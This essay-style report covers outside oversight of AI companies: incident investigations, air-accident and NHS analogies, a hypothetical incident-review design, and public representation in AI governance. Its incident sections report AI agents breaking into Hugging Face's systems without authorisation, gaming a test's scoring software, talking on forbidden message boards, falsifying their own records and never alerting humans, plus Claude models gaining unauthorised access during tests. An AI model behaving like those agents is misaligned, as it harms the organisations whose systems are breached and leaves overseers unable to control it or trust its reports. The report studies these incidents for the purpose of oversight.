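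Partisanship may do less damage in AI than in policing, at least for now. Anthropic found little difference between the parties on most questions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI in a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. People who agree that oversight is needed are less likely to reject its findings along party lines.

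That agreement might not last. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans in the Rutgers project's survey had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, though overall confidence had hardly changed. The partisan gap reversed in under two years, and it could widen if one party came to see a particular evaluator as an opponent. Evaluators can reduce this risk by committing to their methods before they see the results, which makes it harder to accuse them of adjusting the test to get a particular result.

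Companies also have a reason to manage what outsiders say in public, because on the police estimates one published objection cancels the benefit of about three endorsements. A company that cares mainly about its reputation would therefore want control over publication even if it had no trade secrets to protect. It could choose lenient evaluators, keep their objections private, or ask them only about claims it was confident they would endorse. Each of these steps would probably raise the rate of agreement, but would make that agreement less informative to the public.

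## Outsiders in incident reviews and the terms they need

A company has more reason to control what outsiders publish after an accident than before a launch. In a release review, reviewers predict how much harm a model might do, and the company can still delay the model or add safeguards. An incident review deals with harm that has already happened. Injured people may sue, a regulator may open a case, and opposing lawyers may demand any document the reviewers write. The employees who best understand the mistake may be the ones who made it, and they may fear losing their jobs if they explain it.

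Outsiders may also be the victims of an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Unlike evaluators, those organisations have a grievance, and they may also have evidence that Anthropic lacks, because their own logs can show what the models did after getting in.

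Preparing for outside reviewers can improve a company's own search before the reviewers read anything. Anthropic had found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

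### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. Three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, studying what the agents had done and why. Greenblatt took part under a contract with METR. The three published their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August. Their inquiry was separate from the test of OpenAI's monitoring software that METR and Redwood Research carried out that summer.

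On 29 July the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the last.

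OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The agreement excluded those events, as well as how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* notes that OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole two months, but in less depth. The independent inquiry covered the worst week, but readers have only OpenAI's account of what happened before 26 June and after 13 July.

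METR took no fee but accepted free access to OpenAI's models, which the researchers valued at about $400,000 and could use only for the inquiry. They depended on OpenAI's goodwill for computing power, and the company raised their usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the third.

The researchers started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with the contents of the main message board the agents had used. To find out how much was still missing, they randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

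OpenAI then invited the researchers back for a third visit and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. This time they could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection. Many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Without the sampling check, neither the researchers nor their readers would have known that the earlier collection left out most of the attack. OpenAI deserves credit for responding to the result, though the agreement doesn't seem to have required it to.

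The researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI employees. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves, and they couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

They also had far more material than people could read. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, and a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. At 250 words a minute, reading one million tokens would take about 50 hours. Even if each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts had been only that long, one person would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

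Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents wrote more than 1,000 pages, and the researchers checked what they could. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever attacker they were reading about. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous". The researchers noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident they would have caught one.

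The researchers found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, so that they could cheat it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they rarely held off because of ethical doubts, and the researchers found none that tried to alert a human.

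In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also falsified small parts of their own records. The cases the researchers found were obvious experiments, but a more skilful falsification might have gone undetected. They could not rule out that agents had altered other evidence, or that a few relevant agents were missing from the collection. They also could not say whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, because the agreement did not cover that question.

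OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the researchers paraphrased others. They were allowed to tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't mention, and they said it had not. OpenAI commented on several drafts, but the researchers didn't see OpenAI's own report before both were published on the same day.

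Wijk and colleagues also disclosed a worry that an ordinary conflict-of-interest check would miss: a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They admit that this worry influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

### How air-accident investigators use outsiders

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates air accidents without needing an invitation and has legal power to demand evidence. It brings companies and trade unions into its investigations as "parties". After a crash, these might include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, takes part by right.

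An organisation can become a party to an NTSB investigation only if its staff, work or products were involved in the accident and it can provide people who have useful technical knowledge. Those people join working groups on subjects such as the engines or the flight recorders, each led by an NTSB investigator. They help collect and check the facts, and each party can propose conclusions at the end. The Board's staff write the analysis, and its members decide the probable cause.

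The system gives the investigators expertise that no agency could keep on its payroll for every type of aircraft. The parties also check one another's explanations. If the airline blames the pilots, their union will look for a mechanical fault, and if the manufacturer blames poor maintenance, the airline will check the design. An AI company that invites one friendly evaluator does not get this scrutiny from parties with competing interests.

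A party to an investigation can lose its access if it breaks the rules. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024, Boeing became a party to the NTSB's investigation. That June, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information because the company had given journalists details that were not public. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company under investigation decided what the investigators could see and how much they could publish.

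Victims' families have a smaller role. Under a 1996 law, the NTSB briefs them on its progress, where practicable before it briefs the public, and they can attend its public hearings. They can't be parties to the investigation, and neither can lawyers, insurers or anyone representing people claiming damages. The rule is meant to keep lawsuits out of the investigation, but it doesn't treat both sides of a lawsuit alike, because engineers from the airline and the manufacturer help examine the wreckage even though their companies may be defendants.

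Families can accept this more easily because the investigator works for the public and eventually publishes much of the evidence. Congress has also barred the use of the Board's report as evidence in suits for damages, so companies risk less by being candid. A voluntary review at an AI company has neither feature. If it excluded victims without adding these features, the victims would have little reason to accept its findings.

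### How English hospitals involve patients and families

English hospitals give injured people more influence over the inquiry. Since 2014, regulations have required National Health Service (NHS) hospitals to tell patients or their families when an incident in their care has caused significant harm, and to apologise. In 2022 the NHS published a new framework for responding to such incidents. Under its guidance, hospitals should ask patients and families what they want to know, consider their questions when deciding what to investigate, and let them comment on the draft report.

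Families can know things that are missing from the records. Suppose a man dies of an infection after three days on a ward. Six nurses each saw him for one shift, while his daughter sat beside him throughout and noticed on the first evening that he had stopped drinking. She told the night nurse, and she may ask why nobody acted on it. An investigator working only from the charts might not know that they had spoken.

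Research on the effects of involving patients and families relies heavily on interviews. *Patient and Family Involvement in Serious Incident Investigations From the Perspectives of Key Stakeholders* (Ramsey et al., 2022), a review of qualitative studies, found that most patients and families valued being involved. Early, sympathetic listening and a sincere, prompt apology helped to build trust, but an insensitive investigation could add to the original harm. These findings are good evidence of how people experience an investigation. They don't show that hospitals that involve families learn more, or that later patients are safer.

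Hospitals also still investigate most of their own incidents, so a family can help shape the questions and still be dissatisfied that the hospital answers them. An AI company would have the same problem if it asked the people it harmed for questions and then wrote the report alone.

The right model for an AI incident depends partly on who the victims are. Hugging Face has engineers, logs and knowledge of its own systems, much like an airline that joins an NTSB inquiry. Someone whose medical records an AI agent has copied is more like the patient's daughter. That person probably can't interpret the logs, but knows how the theft has affected their life and what the company still hasn't told them.

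### An illustrative incident review

Suppose a company's AI agents break into the records of a chain of clinics and copy thousands of patients' files. Under a hypothetical design that no AI company uses, the company must open an incident review with five outsiders: two specialists in AI and computer security, one representative of the patients, and two members of the public as observers. The specialists lead the review and write the findings. The patients' representative comments on drafts and helps set the questions. The observers have no vote.

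The company would need to accept these terms before any accident, because afterwards its lawyers would have a particular case to defend. The terms would also have to define which events start a review, or the company could avoid one by calling a break-in a technical fault. US Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that he believed the attack on Hugging Face was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies don't have to report such incidents.

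#### Choosing, checking and paying the outsiders

An outside appointing body would keep a list of qualified specialists and assign two within a week. The patients would choose their own delegate, and the observers would be drawn by lot from volunteers. This would prevent the company from choosing people it expects to be lenient. In the agreements OpenAI announced in November, the company often approves each member of an assessment team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Independent selection takes longer, particularly for the delegate. Thousands of patients who have never met can't hold an election in a week, so a patients' charity might have to name a temporary delegate first.

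Each outsider would declare any financial interests, past jobs and close relationships that could affect their judgement. The appointing body would publish any conflict it decided to accept. METR has a similar policy: it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. The conflict check would also have to cover ties to the particular incident. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built, and a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. A specialist who had helped to build such a test could not credibly investigate why it failed. But strict checks narrow an already small field of specialists.

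The delegate can't be impartial and isn't required to be. But the design excludes the patients' lawyers and anyone negotiating compensation for them, because such a person could use confidential papers to win a better settlement. The patients can still sue, but they can't send the person who may be best at arguing their case. Families face the same restriction in air-accident investigations.

The company would pay a fixed sum every year to the appointing body, which would pay all five outsiders for their time. Specialists would then have less reason to please the company, and a delegate with an hourly job could afford to attend. The company would have to keep paying in years without an accident, and it might resent funding someone who attacks it in public.

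The same budget would cover computing, which could easily cost more than the specialists. They would use at least one AI model that had played no part in the incident and read a random sample of the records themselves. Both steps would guard against relying on an AI analyst that shares the attackers' reasoning, as the researchers at OpenAI feared theirs might. But sending confidential transcripts to a rival company's model could expose trade secrets. Running an openly available model on the company's own computers would avoid that but might weaken the analysis.

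Observers and delegates would also need training from the appointing body, perhaps two days on how to read a timeline of events, what the rules allow and how to challenge an expert. Without it, they might let unfamiliar terms pass rather than admit confusion. Observers could train in advance, but delegates would have to train as the inquiry was starting, because nobody knows who the next victims will be.

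#### What each person may see

Some of the evidence could help a criminal repeat the attack, and some of it is private, so the review would have several tiers of access.

| Material | Specialists | Delegate | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that would help someone repeat the attack | Yes, on company premises | No | No |
| Patients' files | Only if a finding depends on them | Only with the patient's consent | No |
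| Internal messages, logs and test records | Yes | Extracts that bear on the agreed questions | The same extracts |
| Timeline, draft findings and the company's comments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| List of everything the company has withheld, with reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These tiers reduce the chance of a leak and stop the company from using one dangerous document as a reason to withhold the whole file. Outside evaluators already work in a similar way. METR described six levels of confidentiality in February 2026. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

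The drawback is that the delegate and the observers must rely on the specialists for whatever they can't read. The specialists, not the company, would therefore choose the extracts, and the delegate could ask them to confirm in writing that a withheld passage matched its description in the list. Leaks would still be possible, because every additional reader is another target, and attackers have already probed METR's systems.

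#### Interviews and legal privilege

The specialists could interview any employee without a manager or company lawyer in the room. The employee could bring a colleague or a personal lawyer, and the company could not punish anyone for an honest answer. This would help the specialists learn about warnings that managers ignored, which employees are unlikely to describe in front of those managers. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, relies on a list of approved employees.

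Employees have reason to want the protection in writing. OpenAI later fired Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, and two other people who worked on safety. Boise State Public Radio's account doesn't connect the dismissals to that investigation, but Korbak's firing might still make employees hesitate to speak to the next investigators.

Private interviews carry a legal risk because a court could order the specialists to hand over their notes, and the patients' lawyers might then use an engineer's frank answer against the company. Congress limited a similar risk for air-accident investigations, and Parliament has protected much of what witnesses tell England's national health safety investigator. A contract between an AI company and its reviewers can't bind a court as these laws do. The specialists would have to warn each witness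 of this, and some witnesses would then say less.

Legal privilege is a further difficulty. It lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court, but sharing them with outsiders can end the protection. A cautious company might therefore run its whole inquiry through its legal department and refuse to show reviewers the results. Under the design, the company could withhold legal advice but not the underlying facts, including computer logs that an engineer had emailed to a lawyer. Disputes over the boundary would take time, and a court might later decide that the company had given up more protection than it intended.

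#### Dissent and redaction

The two specialists and the delegate could each publish a dissent with the report, and the observers could publish a short statement on whether the company had kept to the terms. Allowing dissents prevents the members from hiding a serious disagreement behind vague wording that everyone can sign. A specialist who felt pressure to be gentle could also see a colleague resist it. Public disagreement would mainly hurt the company, since it can reduce trust in both the institution and its overseer, and opposing lawyers will quote the harshest passage.

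The company could ask for redactions only to prevent another attack, protect someone's privacy, preserve legal privilege or keep a trade secret. The report would give the reason for each redaction, and the specialists would add whether they agreed with it and whether any conclusion depended on the missing material. These rules would prevent the company from citing security to remove a fact that was merely embarrassing.

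METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much readers can learn from such statements. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of their text. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. This is reassuring about the review they published, but if Anthropic had used its veto, the review would not have been published and readers could not have learned of the veto from it.

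The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out in November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR stated that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know that this part of the argument exists, though they can't check it.

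An outside reviewer can also judge the company's reasons for redacting material. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public. The illustrative review would also send disputes to a referee from the appointing body, who would decide within five working days. The referee would need access to the most sensitive material, which would add a delay and another person who could leak it. Even a careful description of a redaction might give an attacker a hint, so the referee could approve a vaguer one.

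#### The deadline and the company's reply

The specialists would publish an interim statement of facts after 30 days and a full report after 120. They could extend the second deadline once, by up to 60 days, if they published the reason. The company could not delay either document by withholding its comments. Without a deadline, a company can wait until journalists and lawmakers have lost interest. More than two years after a fire at the oil terminal, the citizens' council in Alaska was still waiting for the report.

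A deadline can also force investigators to publish too soon. The inquiry at OpenAI took four weeks from agreement to publication, and the researchers sent OpenAI their first draft within four days. With a ten-day deadline, they would have relied on transcripts that left out most of the relevant activity. The interim statement would therefore contain only facts the specialists had confirmed and an estimate of how much evidence they had not yet seen. Air-accident investigators similarly tend to issue a preliminary report within about a month and their conclusions a year or more later.

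The company would have 30 days to answer each recommendation in public. It could accept or reject the advice, but it would have to give reasons and, for any change, name the executive responsible and set a date. A year later the same specialists would check what the company had done. In the US, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply to an NTSB recommendation and must explain any refusal.

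In the clinics' case, reviewers might recommend that the company never again run this kind of test on a computer that can reach the internet. A company that disagreed could reply that some tests need a connection and describe the extra monitoring it would use. The patients' delegate could then tell the other patients exactly what the company had refused to do. The duty to reply prevents the company from praising the report and then ignoring it. But it also gives executives a reason to press for vague recommendations that are easy to accept, and it can't make them adopt a burdensome one.

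## Who can speak for a public that is worldwide

Before an AI model is released, nobody knows who it will hurt. After an incident, the victims can sometimes be identified. If an AI agent copies a clinic's files, for example, the clinic knows who its patients are, and they can send a delegate to the inquiry. The neighbours of a chemical plant can be found on a map, but a widely used AI model affects people in every country, many of whom never use it. A translator in Lima might lose her job because of it, or a criminal might use it to attack a hospital in Manila. A bad enough accident could also harm people who are not yet born. No committee can seat all these people, so anyone who wants the public represented has to decide who belongs to it and who may speak for those who are absent.

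### The all-affected principle

Many political theorists start from the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren traces the principle at least to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law, "what touches all must be approved by all". He thinks it appeals to people because they want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

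Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), worked out how far the all-affected principle reaches. A group can't decide by vote who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may vote on that question. Countries use territory or nationality instead, which Goodin treats as rough substitutes for shared interests, since people who live close together usually affect one another. The all-affected principle bases membership directly on whose interests are affected.

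The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply, because whether a decision affects someone can depend on how it turns out. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model that hospitals in Ghana would use to read X-rays. If it releases the model, the patients' care changes, so they should have had a say. If it doesn't, their care stays the same and, on a narrow reading, the decision has not affected them. The company couldn't tell who was entitled to take part until it had decided. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, on any agenda the group might have chosen. Taken strictly, this gives almost everyone in the world a say in almost every decision.

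Goodin saw this as a reason for more global democracy, not as proof that the principle was absurd. Failing that, he saw it as a reason to limit what a group may do to outsiders or to make it compensate them. Compensation is the most practical of these for AI, because a company could accept liability for harm abroad much sooner than anyone could organise a world vote.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but points out that the principle then can't do its original job of drawing boundaries between democratic communities. *All-Affected Principle*, the opening chapter of a 2024 book on the subject, retells a story from the political scientist Robert Dahl. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly. Dahl wondered whether there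 was some wisdom in this. The friend could make a similar case for having a say in what American AI companies release.

One way to narrow the principle is to give more power to people with more at stake. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey defend a version of this. They argue that votes should be equal only when stakes are roughly equal, and that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to justify extra power. For AI, who gets more say would depend on the risk. Job applicants have far more at stake in hiring software than people who will never apply, so they should have more say over it. But a model that could help someone start a pandemic threatens everyone, so weighting votes by stake would still give each person in the world one vote.

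Somebody would also have to measure how much each person has at stake. The 2024 chapter asks whether people who pay more tax should have more votes because they are more affected, and an AI company's investors could claim more say over a release on the same grounds. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) lists other questions that any full version of the principle must answer, such as which interests count and whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect them.

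Another approach is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote only to people whom a decision coerces, such as those who must obey a law. This keeps the electorate small but suits AI companies badly, because releasing a model doesn't force anyone to do anything. If criminals used the model to attack a hospital, the patients would have no claim to a say in the company's decisions. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties in even the best version of the principle and suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle.

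Future people can't take part under any version of the all-affected principle. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that this is no objection to the principle, because we can't affect people who will live several generations from now. Philosophers often defend claims like this by pointing out that today's decisions change who is born, so a particular person in the distant future might not have existed had we chosen differently. Even if this argument is right, it doesn't apply to a child born next year, who will grow up with the models that companies are releasing now.

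For the most dangerous models, neither way of narrowing the principle gives a satisfactory public that is small enough to meet, so a few people have to speak for the rest.

### Four kinds of representative

Charities, unions and campaign groups often claim to speak for people who never elected them. The political theorist Michael Saward argued in the 2000s that all representation begins with such a claim. Someone tells an audience that a person or organisation stands for a group, and the group may accept the claim, dispute it or never hear of it. Winning an election is one way to support the claim. One of Saward's examples is the singer Bono, who said that he represented Africans who had not asked him to.

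The best argument for such organisations is that they can already speak for people across many countries and can employ staff who know the subject. Their weakness is that silence from the people they represent is little evidence that those people approve. Suppose a digital rights group tells an AI company that it represents women harassed with fake sexual images. Most of those women will never learn about the meeting, so they can't object if the group bargains badly. The company can also listen to whichever group makes the easiest demands. The citizens' council in Alaska avoids this by letting named local groups replace their delegates, but there is no comparable list of members for the world's population.

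Governments have a stronger claim where they have won free elections, and they can pass laws and sign treaties. Almost everyone lives under one, so they leave few people out. However, many did not win free elections, and the American and Chinese governments, which have the most influence over AI, have their own reasons to race to develop it. Giving each state an equal vote also distorts representation. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A government's delegate also presents a single position for a country whose people disagree.

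Citizens chosen by lot have no election to win, and nobody has picked them for their opinions. A large enough sample includes people whom no organisation would think of inviting, such as farmers who have never used a chatbot. But the public didn't elect them and can't vote them out. *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative* (Goldberg, 2021) summarises a further objection from the philosopher Cristina Lafont. She argues that members may start out typical, but they hear evidence and arguments that other people don't, and may reach conclusions that most of the public rejects. Lafont says that asking everyone else to accept those conclusions is asking for "blind deference".

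In 2008, John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed a different approach, representing viewpoints instead of people. They called these viewpoints "discourses", meaning shared ways of understanding an issue, each with its own assumptions about what matters. Some people see AI mainly as a race between nations, some as a consumer product that needs ordinary safety rules, some as a technology that could escape human control, and some as a new way for rich countries to exploit poor ones. The world has more than eight billion people but perhaps only a handful of widely shared views like these, so a small body could include an able advocate for each. Researchers can look for the viewpoints by asking people to rank a set of statements and finding patterns in the rankings. They then choose representatives whose rankings closely match one pattern.

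A body that represents viewpoints needs no electoral roll and can work across borders. It can also give a seat to concern for future generations, who can't send representatives. But the researchers who write the statements and interpret the patterns gain a lot of power. Because a view held by half of humanity gets the same representation as one held by 2%, the body is useful for making sure nobody overlooks an argument, though a vote among its members would be weak evidence of what the public wants.

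### What the number of seats allows

If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, the chance that *n* seats filled at random include at least one of its members is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, this gives:

| Seats filled by lot | Chance of at least one member | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.25% |
| 12 | 46% | 12% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 96% |

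Five per cent of the world is about 410 million people, more than the population of the United States. A board of two people chosen by lot from the whole world would include nobody from a group of that size nine times in ten. Even on a board of 12, the group would usually have at most one member, who would have no ally when the others disagreed.

Small panels are also unreliable when they vote. If 60% of the public would reject a particular release, a random panel of 12 would fail to produce a majority against it about a third of the time, compared with about 3% for a panel of 100. A company that consulted several small panels could cite only the result it preferred.

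A world assembly of 1,000 people chosen by lot would have one seat for every 8.2 million people. On average, India would have nearly 180 seats, the United States just over 40 and Kenya about seven. Iceland, with around 400,000 people, would get a seat in only about one draw in 20. This is fair to each person, since everyone has the same chance of being chosen, but Icelanders might not feel represented.

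Organisers can use quotas to make a sample more balanced than chance would. But a small board soon runs out of seats, because two sexes, three age groups and six continents already make 36 combinations. Quotas also can't fully correct for differences in who accepts an invitation. If people who distrust AI companies decline more often than others of the same age, sex and country, an assembly of any size will trust those companies more than the public does.

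A board of 12 can include the main viewpoints and people who have lived with a particular harm, just as FDA advisory committees include patients. But its members can't tell a company how many people share an objection, or consent to a risk on the world's behalf. A company that seats two lay members and then announces that the public approved its model is claiming an approval that two people can't give.

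### What companies and governments have tried

AI companies have already asked large numbers of people for their views. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who helps to design citizens' assemblies, describes the main trials in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, 2026):

| Trial | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum on harassment in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 | 32 |
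| Meta's two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each | Several, in the West and the Global South |
| Anthropic's collective constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 | United States |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's AI-led interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users of Claude | 159 |

Meta ran its 2022 forum with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. People discussed the questions in small groups online, so the results show what they thought after hearing one another. The forums on generative AI covered questions such as how open a chatbot should be with users and how long companies should keep their data. Landemore does not report any Meta product that changed as a result. Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance*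 (2026) that the work has since grown into a consortium of several companies.

Meta still wrote important rules without the public. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) saw press reports about Meta's internal guidelines for its AI as a reminder that a few people often decide such rules in private. Siu is associate director of the Stanford lab that helped run the forums, so she knows how much the public can contribute when a company consults it, and she has an interest in companies doing so more often.

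Anthropic's trial had a more visible effect. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered principles from ordinary Americans and trained an experimental model on them. In some areas the model gave less biased answers than one trained on the company's own list. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to the constitution (the document of principles used in training) for Claude 3. But a small internal team, with input from Claude and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. Landemore objects that the company did not ask the tens of millions of people who use Claude.

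OpenAI gave each of its ten teams $100,000 to build ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. She doesn't say what Meta or Anthropic spent, so it is hard to judge whether a company could afford to repeat these exercises before every major release.

These trials were mostly about how a product should behave or what people wanted from it. None covered whether a company should release a dangerous model or how much risk it may take. They are good evidence that thousands of people in many countries can discuss AI sensibly online, but they did not test whether a company would follow the public's answer when doing so would cost it a lot of money.

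Governments have sometimes gone further. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes a deliberation on fraudulent online advertising with 44 virtual tables of ten people each. Software transcribed and summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. A proposal went forward only if all ten people at the table could live with it. In the same year, 2024, Taiwan passed a law that gave platforms new duties to prevent such advertising. Officials may have wanted those duties anyway, but the participants' ideas at least went to people with the power to legislate.

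Rose cites Tang's finding that new methods of this kind raised Taiwanese citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Such a large change probably has several causes. Taiwan had mass protests in 2014 and changed its governing party in 2016, and its government was handling the pandemic unusually well in 2020.

American states and counties have begun their own trials, including a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, Washington, and panels in Utah. Gardels reports in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* that California's Office of Data and Innovation is using an AI-assisted platform, Engaged California, to ask residents about AI's impact on work and society. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former Anthropic trustee who now runs the company's global affairs, was a key figure in designing the platform.

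Worldwide efforts are at an earlier stage. Organisers launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in September 2024, with climate as its first subject. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, argue that it could later give the public a voice on AI, which the public has mostly lacked at international summits. In 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI campaign asked the United Nations to include community assemblies and global citizen deliberation in its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The campaign launched a white paper in July and was still helping people design the community assemblies in September.

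### The proposal for a witness that rivals could believe

In September 2026, eleven days after Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposed a new role for a global citizens' assembly, which would help rivals trust one another enough to slow down together. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the companies and national governments.

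They see a race among American companies inside a race between the United States and China. The companies and American officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules, so ending that race would remove the best excuse for the one at home.

Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game theory problem from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a certain but much smaller meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing confidence in the others. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead a company or country can gain by racing ahead alone.

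Some invented numbers show why confidence matters. Suppose a company values the four possible results like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Slowing down is better only if *q* is more than two-thirds. A company that is 50% sure its rival will slow down will race, even though both companies would prefer that they both slow down. If it became 80% sure, it would slow down without being forced.

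Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need a way to verify what each is doing and a witness that all of them find credible. Embedded evaluators can do some of the verifying. But evaluators who are brought in by the companies and apply risk limits the companies wrote can't reassure a rival company, still less a rival government. China has little reason to accept an American company's word that the evaluators it invited were satisfied. It might take more notice of an assembly with hundreds of Chinese, Indian, African and American members who had all heard the same evidence.

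The argument depends heavily on the numbers in the table. If racing alone were worth 5 to the company instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and no witness could change that. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world for decades may well see the race this way. Landemore and Tang reply that a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader, is worth less than a shared slowdown. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is, and an assembly could change that belief only slowly.

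Early reactions were discouraging. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece by the campaign group Eumans, reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. Amodei himself wrote that companies in democracies can't slow down by more than America's lead over China. These statements may be partly bargaining, but neither government was asking for an outside observer at the companies' safety reviews.

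### Speed, expertise, authority and the choice of convener

More than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar forums have met around the world, according to DemNext's *New Paper*, but DemNext, which promotes them, admits that they are slow, use a lot of resources and are hard to expand. Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for choosing citizens by lot to govern AI in their 2023 *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Landemore now doubts there is enough time to begin with in-person meetings across the world.

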